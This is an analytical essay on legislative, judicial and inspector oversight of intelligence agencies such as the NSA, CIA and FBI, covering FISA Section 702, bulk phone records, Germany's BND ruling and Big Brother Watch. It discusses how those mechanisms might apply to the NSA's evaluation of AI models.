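The two intelligence committees have cleared staff and secure rooms. By law, the agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. The president must approve any covert action (a secret operation to influence events abroad) in a written "finding" and normally send it to the committees before the operation starts.

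The committees also influence intelligence spending. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in the 2027 financial year, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. That total is public, but the breakdown is in a classified schedule that would have the force of law once the bill passed. Any senator may read the schedule, subject to Senate rules. The committee can forbid particular kinds of spending too. Its report on the bill bars the National Counterterrorism Center from using any of the money to analyze terrorist threats with no identified foreign connection. An agency has less room to dispute the meaning of a spending ban than that of a vague duty to respect civil liberties.

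But the committee's majority decides how to use these powers. Before the committee met on 20 May 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, filed two amendments to the bill's classified annex. The amendments concerned intelligence activities that worried him. The Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that they had missed the deadline. Wyden appealed and lost by nine votes to eight. He wrote afterwards that he had filed the amendments five days in advance, and that the majority had denied him even a chance to discuss the activities. He could not remember the committee refusing to consider such an amendment at all in his more than 25 years as a member.

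Wyden and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, voted against the bill and published their objections, but they could not say what the activities were. Voters know that two senators with access to the secrets are deeply concerned, but cannot judge whether the concern is justified.

### Telling only eight people

When a covert action is exceptionally sensitive, the law allows the president to limit further who is informed, telling only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees.

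After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration briefed only a small group of congressional leaders on a new NSA programme that intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. The programme was intelligence collection rather than covert action, so the exception allowing limited briefings on covert action did not obviously apply. Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service concluded in a 2006 memorandum that the limited briefings appeared inconsistent with the law.

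The briefings gave Congress very little control. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

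Rockefeller could arguably have pushed harder, but it is unclear what that would have achieved. He couldn't hold a hearing, commission an analysis or explain to colleagues why they should cut a budget, and the administration could still say it had briefed Congress. In 2010, Congress tightened the rules for covert action. A president who restricts a briefing must now give the full committees a general description of the finding and reconsider the restriction within 180 days. These rules would have helped the rest of the committee more than they would have helped Rockefeller, whose main problem was that he could not consult anyone.

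Officials would be tempted to use a similar arrangement for AI. If they found a model that could break widely used encryption, they would have good reason to tell as few people as possible. But eight legislators without technical staff would struggle to assess whether the finding was correct.

### The CIA and the Senate's computers

The CIA also limited its briefings on the secret prisons where it held and tortured terrorism suspects after 2001. Most members of the Senate committee first heard about the interrogation methods in September 2006, on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. In December 2007, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The committee, chaired by the Democrat Dianne Feinstein, voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 for a full inquiry.

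The CIA made the committee's staff read its files in a building it had leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had set up, instead of handing them over. The agency agreed to stay out of the committee's part of the network. It provided more than six million pages through this system. In 2010, CIA personnel removed the staff's access to about 900 documents that the agency had already provided.

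The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review begun under an earlier director, Leon Panetta. According to Feinstein, the review supported some of the committee's harshest conclusions, which the CIA was officially disputing. In January 2014, the agency's director, John Brennan, told her that CIA personnel had searched the committee's part of the network to find out how her staff had obtained the review. A CIA lawyer then reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

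Feinstein described all this in a Senate speech in March. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate. In July, the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, or caused others to do so, and that the criminal referral rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted neither side, and in January 2015 a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline for the five.

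The committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages in December 2014. It reported that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongfully, and had misled the White House and Congress about how brutal the interrogations were and how much they achieved. The CIA disputed much of this. Republicans, who had pulled out of the inquiry in 2009, objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers. The full study, about 6,700 pages long, is still secret.

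The clearest result came in 2015, when Congress restricted interrogators across the government to the methods in the Army's field manual. This was a real constraint, but the interrogation programme had ended years earlier, and a Justice Department inquiry into the deaths of detainees had closed without charges. The officers who searched the Senate's files were the subject of an embarrassing report.

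Feinstein's staff worked for a committee with subpoena power, yet they still used computers owned by the agency they were investigating. Anyone overseeing the NSA's tests of AI models could easily end up in the same position, since the test records and perhaps the models will be stored on the NSA's own systems.

### A surveillance power with an expiry date

The exposure of the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme in 2005 eventually led Congress to authorise something similar in Section 702 of FISA, passed in 2008. Congress attached a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

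The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains how Section 702 differs from ordinary FISA rules, which require the government to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 drops that requirement for foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the collected data. The FISA Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certification and can approve surveillance under it for up to a year. The government then chooses the individual targets itself and orders communications companies to help.

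The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, according to Michigan Public (2026). The government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on this collection. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. Congress has argued longest over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collection for an American.

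Neither side won that argument in 2026. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) recounts that in the spring the House rejected both an 18-month renewal of Section 702 without changes and a five-year renewal with some changes. Congress extended the law to 30 April and then for another 45 days. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democrats who might have voted for renewal then refused, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported. A final House vote failed on 11 June, and the law lapsed at the end of the next day, for the first time since 2008.

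Surveillance continued because the FISA Court had approved new certifications on 17 March, and Congress had long before provided that existing certifications would remain valid after the statute expired. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) notes that a similar provision was tested in court in 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey a government order during a gap between two surveillance laws and the FISA Court made it comply. Companies that refuse now face fines of $250,000 a day or more.

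Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, was less sure and warned of "high-stakes litigation" and a possible interruption in collection, according to News From The States. But the law looks fairly clear on this point, and the Congressional Research Service also reads it as preserving the orders to companies and the companies' protection from lawsuits. In November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) still gave 17 March 2027 as the date collection would have to stop.

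Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and the new Congress will take over in January. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before then. Jim Himes, who is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee next year, also wants to act early because, he said, waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them. As of 20 November, Congress had not renewed the law.

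### Does expiry give Congress leverage?

An agency normally keeps a power unless Congress acts to remove it, and Congress often does not act. A sunset clause makes the power expire unless Congress renews it, so inaction favors the agency's critics.

The need to renew expiring powers has led to some concessions. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it required FBI agents to get a supervisor's approval before searching for Americans and barred political appointees from approving searches. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) cites those rules as evidence that the reforms are working. A warrant requirement failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The bill's supporters seem unlikely to have allowed such a close vote if they had not needed to pass something.

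In April 2026, Wyden obtained an agreement to release a secret FISA Court ruling as part of the deal for the 45-day extension, according to the Miami Herald. Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the administration to publish the ruling within 15 days. By 22 June, the Congressional Research Service could find no sign that it had. Congress had already granted the extension and had no obvious way to enforce the agreement.

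The June lapse of Section 702 gave Congress only weak leverage over the administration. Privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), correctly assured legislators that surveillance would continue without the statute. This made it much easier to vote against the extension, but it also meant that the administration could lose the vote and keep the surveillance for nine months, which makes March the more important deadline.

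The government may also look for a way around the deadline. A few days before the lapse, Cotton and Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose and other ways to collect on them. They also wanted the agencies to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order might face a serious legal challenge, but the request shows how quickly a president's allies will consider bypassing Congress.

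Still, Himes's hurry is good evidence that expiry matters, because he supports the power and expects to have to concede more to renew it after January. If renewal passes inside a defence bill that few members dare to oppose, the reformers will lose most of their leverage. If it doesn't, they will negotiate with much of the intelligence the president receives at stake. A legislature could make every deadline this serious by having court approvals expire with the statute, but it would then risk losing intelligence whenever it failed to agree.

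None of this helps with the NSA's role in judging AI models. That role comes from Executive Order 14409, which Congress never voted for and so does not need to renew.

### Secret agencies with opaque machines

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House legal adviser, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes all this oversight harder. The first black box is the secrecy around national security. The second is the AI that agencies are now adopting behind that secrecy, because even its users often can't explain its reasoning.

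Legislative oversight depends heavily on asking officials for their reasons. Feinstein's staff could reconstruct the detention programme because CIA officers had written millions of pages about what they were doing. If an AI system had chosen the suspects, the files might contain a list of names with a confidence score beside each, and the officer in charge might honestly be unable to say more. Legislators would need engineers to work out whether the system was any good, and Deeks worries that legislators lack the expertise.

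She proposes a partial remedy modelled on the rules for covert action. The president would have to approve the riskiest uses of AI in national security and notify Congress of them. This would at least make someone responsible for each decision, but it would have the same weaknesses as the covert action rules, including the temptation to notify only eight members of Congress.

Deeks is mainly concerned with agencies that use AI, while the NSA under the executive order is testing AI that others built. A benchmark is easier to oversee than a system that picks targets, because a cleared expert could rerun the test and check the score. For such tests, ordinary secrecy is the bigger obstacle. Her argument applies more fully to the treaty monitoring that Scher and colleagues envisage. If an NSA system flagged a Chinese smelter as a hidden data centre, a committee might have to judge the case for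 sabotage or a military strike based on a pattern that no analyst could explain.

### What Congress has asked about AI

The 2027 intelligence bill contains eleven sections on AI. One would make the Director of National Intelligence report any novel use of AI to the committees before the agencies deploy it, which would partly achieve what Deeks wants. Another would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center offer outside researchers a test-bed for security work, including tests of models before release. The committee also wants an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the United States joins any AI agreement with a foreign government. If that requirement becomes law, legislators would learn early about the problems of verifying a treaty.

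The committee approved the bill on 20 May, two weeks before Trump signed the executive order. None of its eleven sections sets rules for how the NSA director designates a model. Legislators have mostly raised that subject in letters. In their August letter, which Sen. Schiff's office published, Warner and four other Democrats asked the administration nine questions, including whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials had for the changes to models they requested informally, and how officials recorded those requests. This last question bears directly on the reported pauses in cryptographic research.

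Other senators have asked narrower questions. In March, a letter on Warner's U.S. Senate (2026) website asked an AI supplier whether it had any legally enforceable protection against the use of its model for unlawful bulk surveillance of Americans. In October, two Democrats asked how much industry had influenced the unpublished framework, as Gold reported. The Republican Todd Young pressed the White House for more AI oversight in September, according to Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*. Two months later, Rounds, also a Republican, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell sent a letter urging Clayton's task force to do more about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

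Warner, Young and Rounds all sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee. So do Ted Budd, who had asked the White House to let the civilian testers keep publishing, and two more signatories of the August letter, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly. At least six of the committee's 17 members have therefore publicly pressed the administration about AI this year. The August letter asked which officials and agencies were responsible for evaluating the models, even though three of its signatories sit on the committee, which the NSA is legally required to keep informed. Some of the six may have received fuller answers in private, and a public letter is an easy way for a politician to appear active.

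## Courts that authorise or review surveillance

Congress usually learns about surveillance after it has begun. A court can stop surveillance before it starts if the law requires prior authorisation, which is advance approval from a court or an independent person. The United States has had a secret court for this purpose since 1978. European judges have also examined whole surveillance laws in public, in cases brought by people who could not prove that anyone had spied on them.

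### How the FISA Court works

The FISA Court has eleven judges, who also serve as federal trial judges. The Chief Justice alone chooses them. Under the U.S. Code, they serve for at most seven years and cannot be reappointed. The surveillance agencies have no say over the judges' pay or careers, so the judges are independent in the usual sense, though critics object to one person choosing the whole court.

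To watch someone inside the United States, the government normally submits a sworn application that the Attorney General has approved. According to the Congressional Research Service, the application must identify or describe the target and give facts suggesting that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the places to be monitored. It must also state what information the government wants, how long the surveillance will last and how the government will limit what it collects about Americans. The judge then decides whether the facts amount to probable cause.

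Only the government usually argues at hearings on surveillance requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), because a suspected spy who heard about the hearing would stop using the phone. Judges also hear only one side before issuing ordinary search warrants, but a criminal defendant normally finds out about the search and can challenge it before trial. Most FISA targets never find out, so there is often no later hearing at which they can challenge the surveillance.

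### Is it a rubber stamp?

From 1979 to 2012, the court approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. The figures for 2025 show that critics were too hasty in calling it a rubber stamp. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it had filed 254 final applications. Of these, 250 sought electronic surveillance, and the judges approved all 250, modifying eight.

The same letter includes a second count, from the courts' own administrators, which starts at the draft stage. Of the 257 drafts the court received, it granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright. By this count, the judges changed or refused 39% of the drafts.

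The counts differ because the government must send the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court can then raise questions, and the government can rewrite or withdraw the application before it becomes final. Government lawyers also learn what the judges will accept, and presumably submit few hopeless applications.

The 39% figure doesn't prove that the review is strong, either. A modification might be a major new restriction or a shorter time limit, and the statistics don't distinguish between them. A judge can also test an application only against the facts the government puts in it, and inspectors have found errors in applications that the court had approved. Nobody publishes how often the court approves something it should have refused, which is the number that would settle the argument.

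### Approving a programme instead of a person

Section 702, the lapsed power to collect foreigners' communications, gives judges a much smaller role than individual orders do. The figure for Section 702 targets comes from anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which cites the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| | Individual order | Section 702 approval |
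|---|---|---|
| What the judge examines | The case against one target | Rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the data |
| What the government must show | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | That the rules comply with the statute and the Constitution |
| Who chooses the targets | The government proposes and a judge approves each one | The government |
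| Targets in 2025 | Between 500 and 999 | 349,823 |

There is a practical case for approving programmes rather than individual targets. If the eleven judges had considered every Section 702 target individually, each would have had to decide about 87 a day, every day of the year. But a judge who approves only the rules cannot ask why the government wants to watch a particular person. She can ask whether the agencies obeyed the previous year's rules, but she depends heavily on the agencies for the answer.

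### The phone records of nearly everyone

The largest known failure of this kind of review began in May 2006, when the FISA Court first approved the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Every day, phone companies had to hand over the numbers, times and lengths of their customers' calls, including calls within the United States, but not what anyone said. Judge Gerard Lynch (2015) pointed out in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* that these records were still revealing, since a call to a hotline may show that someone is an addict or is considering suicide.

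The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The section let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised investigation. The government conceded that almost none of the phone records had anything to do with terrorism. It argued that the complete collection was still relevant because the NSA needed to search all of it to find the few records that would reveal unknown terrorist contacts.

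The FISA Court accepted this, though it did not explain its reading of the statute in a full opinion until August 2013. It did limit searches. Analysts could start only from a phone number for which they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each number had 100 contacts, a single search could reach a million numbers.

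In January 2009, the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had been breaking the rules. Since the programme's earliest days, the agency had compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its analysts. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the required standard (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). The U.S. government (2009) admitted that the court's order did not permit this use of the list and that the NSA had described the list to the court inaccurately.

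In an order of 2 March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had "frequently and systemically violated" the court's procedures. He made the agency get the court's approval for each search except in emergencies, a restriction that lasted about six months, but he let the daily collection continue. On 30 April, the NSA reported that analysts were still searching and storing records in breach of the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

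The court kept renewing the programme about every 90 days, 41 times in all by early 2015. Walton had the independence and power to stop the collection, and eventually the facts, which is more than most overseers of intelligence ever have. But he got those facts more than two and a half years late, from the people he was supervising. The court also kept treating the problem as one of compliance. It paid much less attention to whether Section 215 allowed the programme at all, and nobody was present to raise that question.

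### An open court reads the same law

In June 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret order to the phone company Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued within a week. It lost in the trial court but won on appeal in May 2015.

Lynch agreed with the government that "relevant" is a generous standard, and that courts had approved some very broad demands for documents, including one for more than two years of Western Union money-order applications from Kansas City and another for seven years of a doctor's patient records. But each of those demands concerned a particular investigation or a fixed period. The phone orders had no such limits, and the government had not named the investigation to which everybody's calls were relevant. Lynch called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted".

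The appeals court found the programme unlawful without deciding whether it was also unconstitutional, and it did not order an immediate stop. Congress had to act anyway because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June. On 2 June it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215. The Act left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request those connected to a specific term, such as a phone number. The FISA Court still allowed bulk collection to resume for a 180-day transition, according to the ACLU. The NSA stopped using the replacement system in 2019, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

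The Act also tried to fix the one-sided hearings. The FISA Court must now keep a list of at least five outside advocates, known as amici curiae, or "friends of the court". It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that an appointment is not appropriate. In 2016, for example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review appointed Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who had represented Yahoo in its earlier fight against surveillance orders, in its *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order*. The court rejected his argument that the government needed a stronger legal basis to collect digits that people dial after a call connects.

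In 2024, Congress extended the rule on advocates to the annual reviews of Section 702. It also required the court to have a lawyer write an analysis of the weaknesses in each surveillance application that targets an American. But an advocate may address only the issues the court picks, and sees only the material the court considers relevant.

An advocate alone would probably not have stopped the phone programme in 2006, since the New York trial judge heard the ACLU's full argument in 2013 and still sided with the government. But an advocate would have made it much harder for the surveillance court to approve the programme without explaining why.

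The FREEDOM Act also requires the government to review significant FISA Court opinions for publication, currently within 180 days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the court's March 2025 opinion on Section 702 after 178 days (ODNI, 2025). The March 2026 opinion was due by 13 September but had not been published by then, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion in late November.

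Public accounts of that opinion suggest that the old problem has returned. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the judge renewed the programme but objected to filtering tools that agencies had built to process messages. The FBI had already switched off one such tool, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), after the Justice Department concluded that using it meant searching the raw data. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but the real fall could be smaller if staff ran uncounted searches through such tools.

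### People who can't prove that anyone watched them

The ACLU could sue over its phone records because of the leak. An American court will hear a case only from someone with "standing", which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Secret surveillance makes standing very hard to show.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702. They worked with foreigners whom the United States might well want to watch, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because their claimed injury was speculative. For it to occur, the government would have to target their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the FISA Court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications and pick up the claimants' own messages in the process.

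The claimants had also spent money to avoid surveillance, but the majority dismissed those costs as a product of their own fear. The records that could have proved their case were classified.

Even proof of interception may not be enough to get a case heard. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the NSA's collection from internet cables, and in 2021 an appeals court threw out the case because hearing it would have risked exposing state secrets.

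People facing criminal charges have a better chance of challenging surveillance because the government must tell them if it plans to use evidence from it, but that notice can come late. Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident, was already serving a 15-year sentence for attempting to support terrorists when the government revealed that some of its evidence came from Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), a trial court later held that officials generally need a warrant to search the collected data for an American or a permanent resident, which contradicts a 2024 ruling by the FISA Court. The judge still let the evidence stand because the agents had followed the rules of the time, and Hasbajrami's second appeal is pending.

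### Germany's constitutional court, 2020

Europeans can bring surveillance laws before a court more easily. Reporters Without Borders and a group of mostly foreign journalists challenged the law governing the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, which searched international communications in bulk. The government argued that the German constitution did not protect foreigners abroad from such searches.

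On 19 May 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it did. German officials must respect the privacy of communications and the freedom of the press wherever they act. The court accepted that bulk surveillance could be lawful, but it found the existing law unconstitutional and gave the legislature until the end of 2021 to replace it. The new law had to meet some demanding conditions:

- It had to define the purposes of surveillance precisely and limit the volume of data and the area covered.
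- Journalists, lawyers and others with a duty of confidentiality needed special protection.
- The BND could share personal information only under defined conditions, including checks on how foreign partners would use it.
- Independent overseers needed their own budget and staff. One body, working like a court, had to be able to make binding decisions, while another had to be able to inspect the service on its own initiative.
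- The BND could not use the "third party rule" to keep a partner's information from these overseers.

The last condition addresses a problem that Scher and colleagues noted in their draft AI treaty. The German court expected the BND to negotiate agreements under which its overseers would not count as third parties.

The legislature rewrote the law in 2021 and created an Independent Control Council. The council's judicial arm, made up of six former senior federal judges and prosecutors, reviews the BND's main bulk surveillance orders before they take effect. This was a large change, but the limit on volume is loose, as the BND may collect from up to 30% of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks. Reporters Without Borders has challenged the new law too. In October 2024, the court also found fault with a separate power to scan traffic between Germany and other countries for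 cyber threats, and gave legislators until the end of 2026 to fix it.

### Big Brother Watch, 2021

The European Court of Human Rights went less far in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Campaign groups and journalists had challenged GCHQ's bulk interception after the Snowden disclosures. The court lets people complain about the mere existence of a secret surveillance law if it might affect them and their own country offers no effective remedy, so the claimants did not face the problem of proof that claimants face in American courts.

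The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 25 May 2021 that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has "end-to-end safeguards". Someone independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, though this need not be a judge. Officials must assess at each stage whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. An independent body must supervise the work, and people must be able to have it reviewed afterwards.

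Britain's old system failed in three ways: a minister issued the warrants without independent approval, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts could search for a named person without prior internal approval. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

On the same day, it ruled against Sweden, even though Sweden did have a court that approved bulk interception in advance. The Swedish system had no adequate review afterwards and no clear duty to consider privacy before sharing intelligence abroad.

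The judgment came nearly eight years after the first complaint. Its immediate effect was modest because Britain had already replaced the law in 2016 and given judicial commissioners the job of approving ministers' warrants. Britain has since required independent approval for deliberate searches for journalists' confidential material. One of the Strasbourg judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought his colleagues had conceded far too much and opened the way to an electronic Big Brother.

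### What could a court decide about AI?

Data-centre inspections are the easiest form of monitoring for courts to oversee, because American judges have handled similar requests for decades. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Inspectors can get one without suspecting a violation if they chose the site under a neutral plan. Congress's 1998 law on chemical-weapons inspections also provides for warrants. For a data centre, a judge could check the grounds for the inspection and limit which rooms, machines and records the inspectors may see.

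A court's real power to refuse could still conflict with a treaty. Scher and colleagues would give a country 24 hours to admit inspectors, so an American judge who refused could put the United States in breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for this by letting states take account of their constitutional rules on searches, and an AI treaty could use the same wording.

The NSA would not normally need a judge's authorisation to spy on a suspicious smelter in China. FISA mainly covers surveillance inside the United States and surveillance of Americans, which leaves most overseas collection to the executive. Under the German ruling, comparable bulk surveillance by the BND would need independent oversight.

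The government would find it harder to demand a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough hardware run the model. Section 215 might once have supported such a demand, since it covered "any tangible things". But when it lapsed, the law on business records went back to its 1998 form, which covers only certain kinds of business and requires facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power, so the government would probably need another statute.

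With a suitable statute, a court could require officials to explain why they need a particular model's weights, and could reject a demand for every company's weights in case some prove useful later. Lynch's reasoning about phone records would apply quite directly to such a demand. A court could also restrict who uses the copy and order its deletion, but it would struggle to know whether the NSA had obeyed. The NSA's misuse of the alert list went unnoticed for more than two years despite detailed court orders, and misuse of a copied model could be just as hard to detect.

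Courts could do least about the secret capability threshold. Judges generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and a designation formally has none. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June plainly had consequences, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

A constitutional claim might still succeed. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), an appeals court considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The court would not review the president's view of the danger, but it held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An AI developer under a binding order could claim the same right. This would help if, for example, the NSA had tested the wrong version of a model, but much less if the dispute concerned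 the classified benchmark.

Judges would probably defer to the NSA on whether the threshold is in the right place, because that is a technical judgment. But the FISA Court can appoint outside technical experts, and its *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists at least four people from technology and cybersecurity organisations. An expert with a clearance could rerun the benchmark and tell the judge whether it measures anything useful. For now, the FISA Court has no role under Executive Order 14409, and no developer has a clear right to bring the question to any other court.

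## Inspectors, review boards and commissioners

The FISA Court's judges depend on what the government shows them, and a Senate committee's staff have limited time to request information. Many democracies also employ specialists whose only job is to examine intelligence services. They have security clearances and standing access to files and computer systems. The better-equipped offices have engineers who can tell whether a database does what its operators claim. Inspectors can also return a year later to check whether anything has changed, after a committee has moved on to another scandal.

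American inspectors general and Canada's review agency can only advise, while British commissioners and a Dutch board can veto an operation before it starts. Even an adviser with good access would be useful in overseeing the NSA's testing of AI models. A resident inspector could check whether the testers used the right version of a model, or whether a copy had ended up with the agency's own hackers.

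### What an inspector finds in the files

Since 1978, Congress has placed inspectors general inside federal departments to investigate waste and misconduct. They report to both the department head and Congress. The NSA has its own inspector general, and the Justice Department's has a staff of about 500.

Inspectors have sometimes had to fight for access to records. From 2010, the FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, citing laws on wiretaps, grand juries and credit reports. The department's lawyers largely backed the FBI in 2015, and Congress overruled them a year later. The Defense Secretary can still halt an inquiry by the department's inspector general to protect national security, but must tell Congress.

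The best-known inquiry concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FISA Court approved surveillance of him four times in 2016 and 2017. Staff of the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, then read more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. In December 2019 Horowitz reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that the CIA had earlier approved Page as a contact and received information from him about Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open its wider investigation.

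The Justice Department then conceded that the last two applications were invalid. Four judges had approved the surveillance without learning any of this, because the omitted facts were in files that only the FBI had read.

Page had powerful friends who demanded an inquiry. To find out how the FBI treated other people, Horowitz's auditors picked 29 applications from eight field offices. FBI rules require each application to have a "Woods file" of documents supporting every factual claim. The FBI could not find four of the files. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. By September 2021 they had counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedure in the 29 applications. They also reported that about 180 of more than 7,000 applications since 2015 had missing or incomplete files.

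The FBI and the Justice Department counted 209 factual errors in the 29 applications and judged only four material. If they were right, most of the surveillance would probably have gone ahead anyway. But the department was assessing applications it had filed itself. A Woods file also supports only the claims an agent chose to make, so it can't show what the agent left out, and omissions were the main problem in the Page case.

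### Dismissal by email

On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general in short emails that cited "changing priorities". The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general and formerly the NSA's, was among those dismissed.

Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone. She reasoned that Trump could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

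Her reasoning is hard to fault, and it shows how little the notice rule protects inspectors. The rule gives Congress a month to object, which helps only if Congress wants to. The inspectors' offices kept operating under acting heads, with most of their career staff in place, but an acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid embarrassing the White House.

### Should the programme exist at all?

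Even a fearless inspector mostly checks whether officials followed the rules. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran the civil-rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, thinks this focus can do harm. In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015), she described how the NSA came to treat civil liberties as a matter of legal compliance. The agency enlarged its compliance staff to about 300 after the FISA Court caught it misusing telephone records in 2009.

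Schlanger accepted that this made the NSA more law-abiding. She objected that lawyers and compliance staff ask whether the agency may do something, and once they answer yes, few people inside ask whether it should. The agency gives weight to the interests of people under surveillance only as far as some rule protects them. Rules written in secret by the executive, or by judges who hear mainly from the executive, may not protect them much.

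An inspector could give the NSA's AI testing a clean report on the same basis if the testers stored every model securely and returned it within 30 days. That would not settle whether a code-breaking agency should be judging the models at all.

The American body best placed to ask such questions has been the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The commission on the September 11 attacks proposed it, and Congress created it in 2004 within the Executive Office of the President. White House staff made more than 200 changes to its first report. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007, and Congress rebuilt the board that year as an independent agency. It has five members with six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members can read classified files and publish their conclusions, but they cannot stop the programs they review.

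In 2014 the board published two reports that reached very different conclusions. The first, in January, concerned the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Three of the five members concluded that the statute provided no adequate basis for the programme and that the government should end it. The board also examined the cases officials cited in its defence, and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

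That finding answered Schlanger's question. Congress ended the collection 16 months later. The finding was only part of the reason, because by then Congress also faced an adverse court ruling and an expiring statute. But outsiders could not have tested the claim that the programme was useful, since the evidence was secret.

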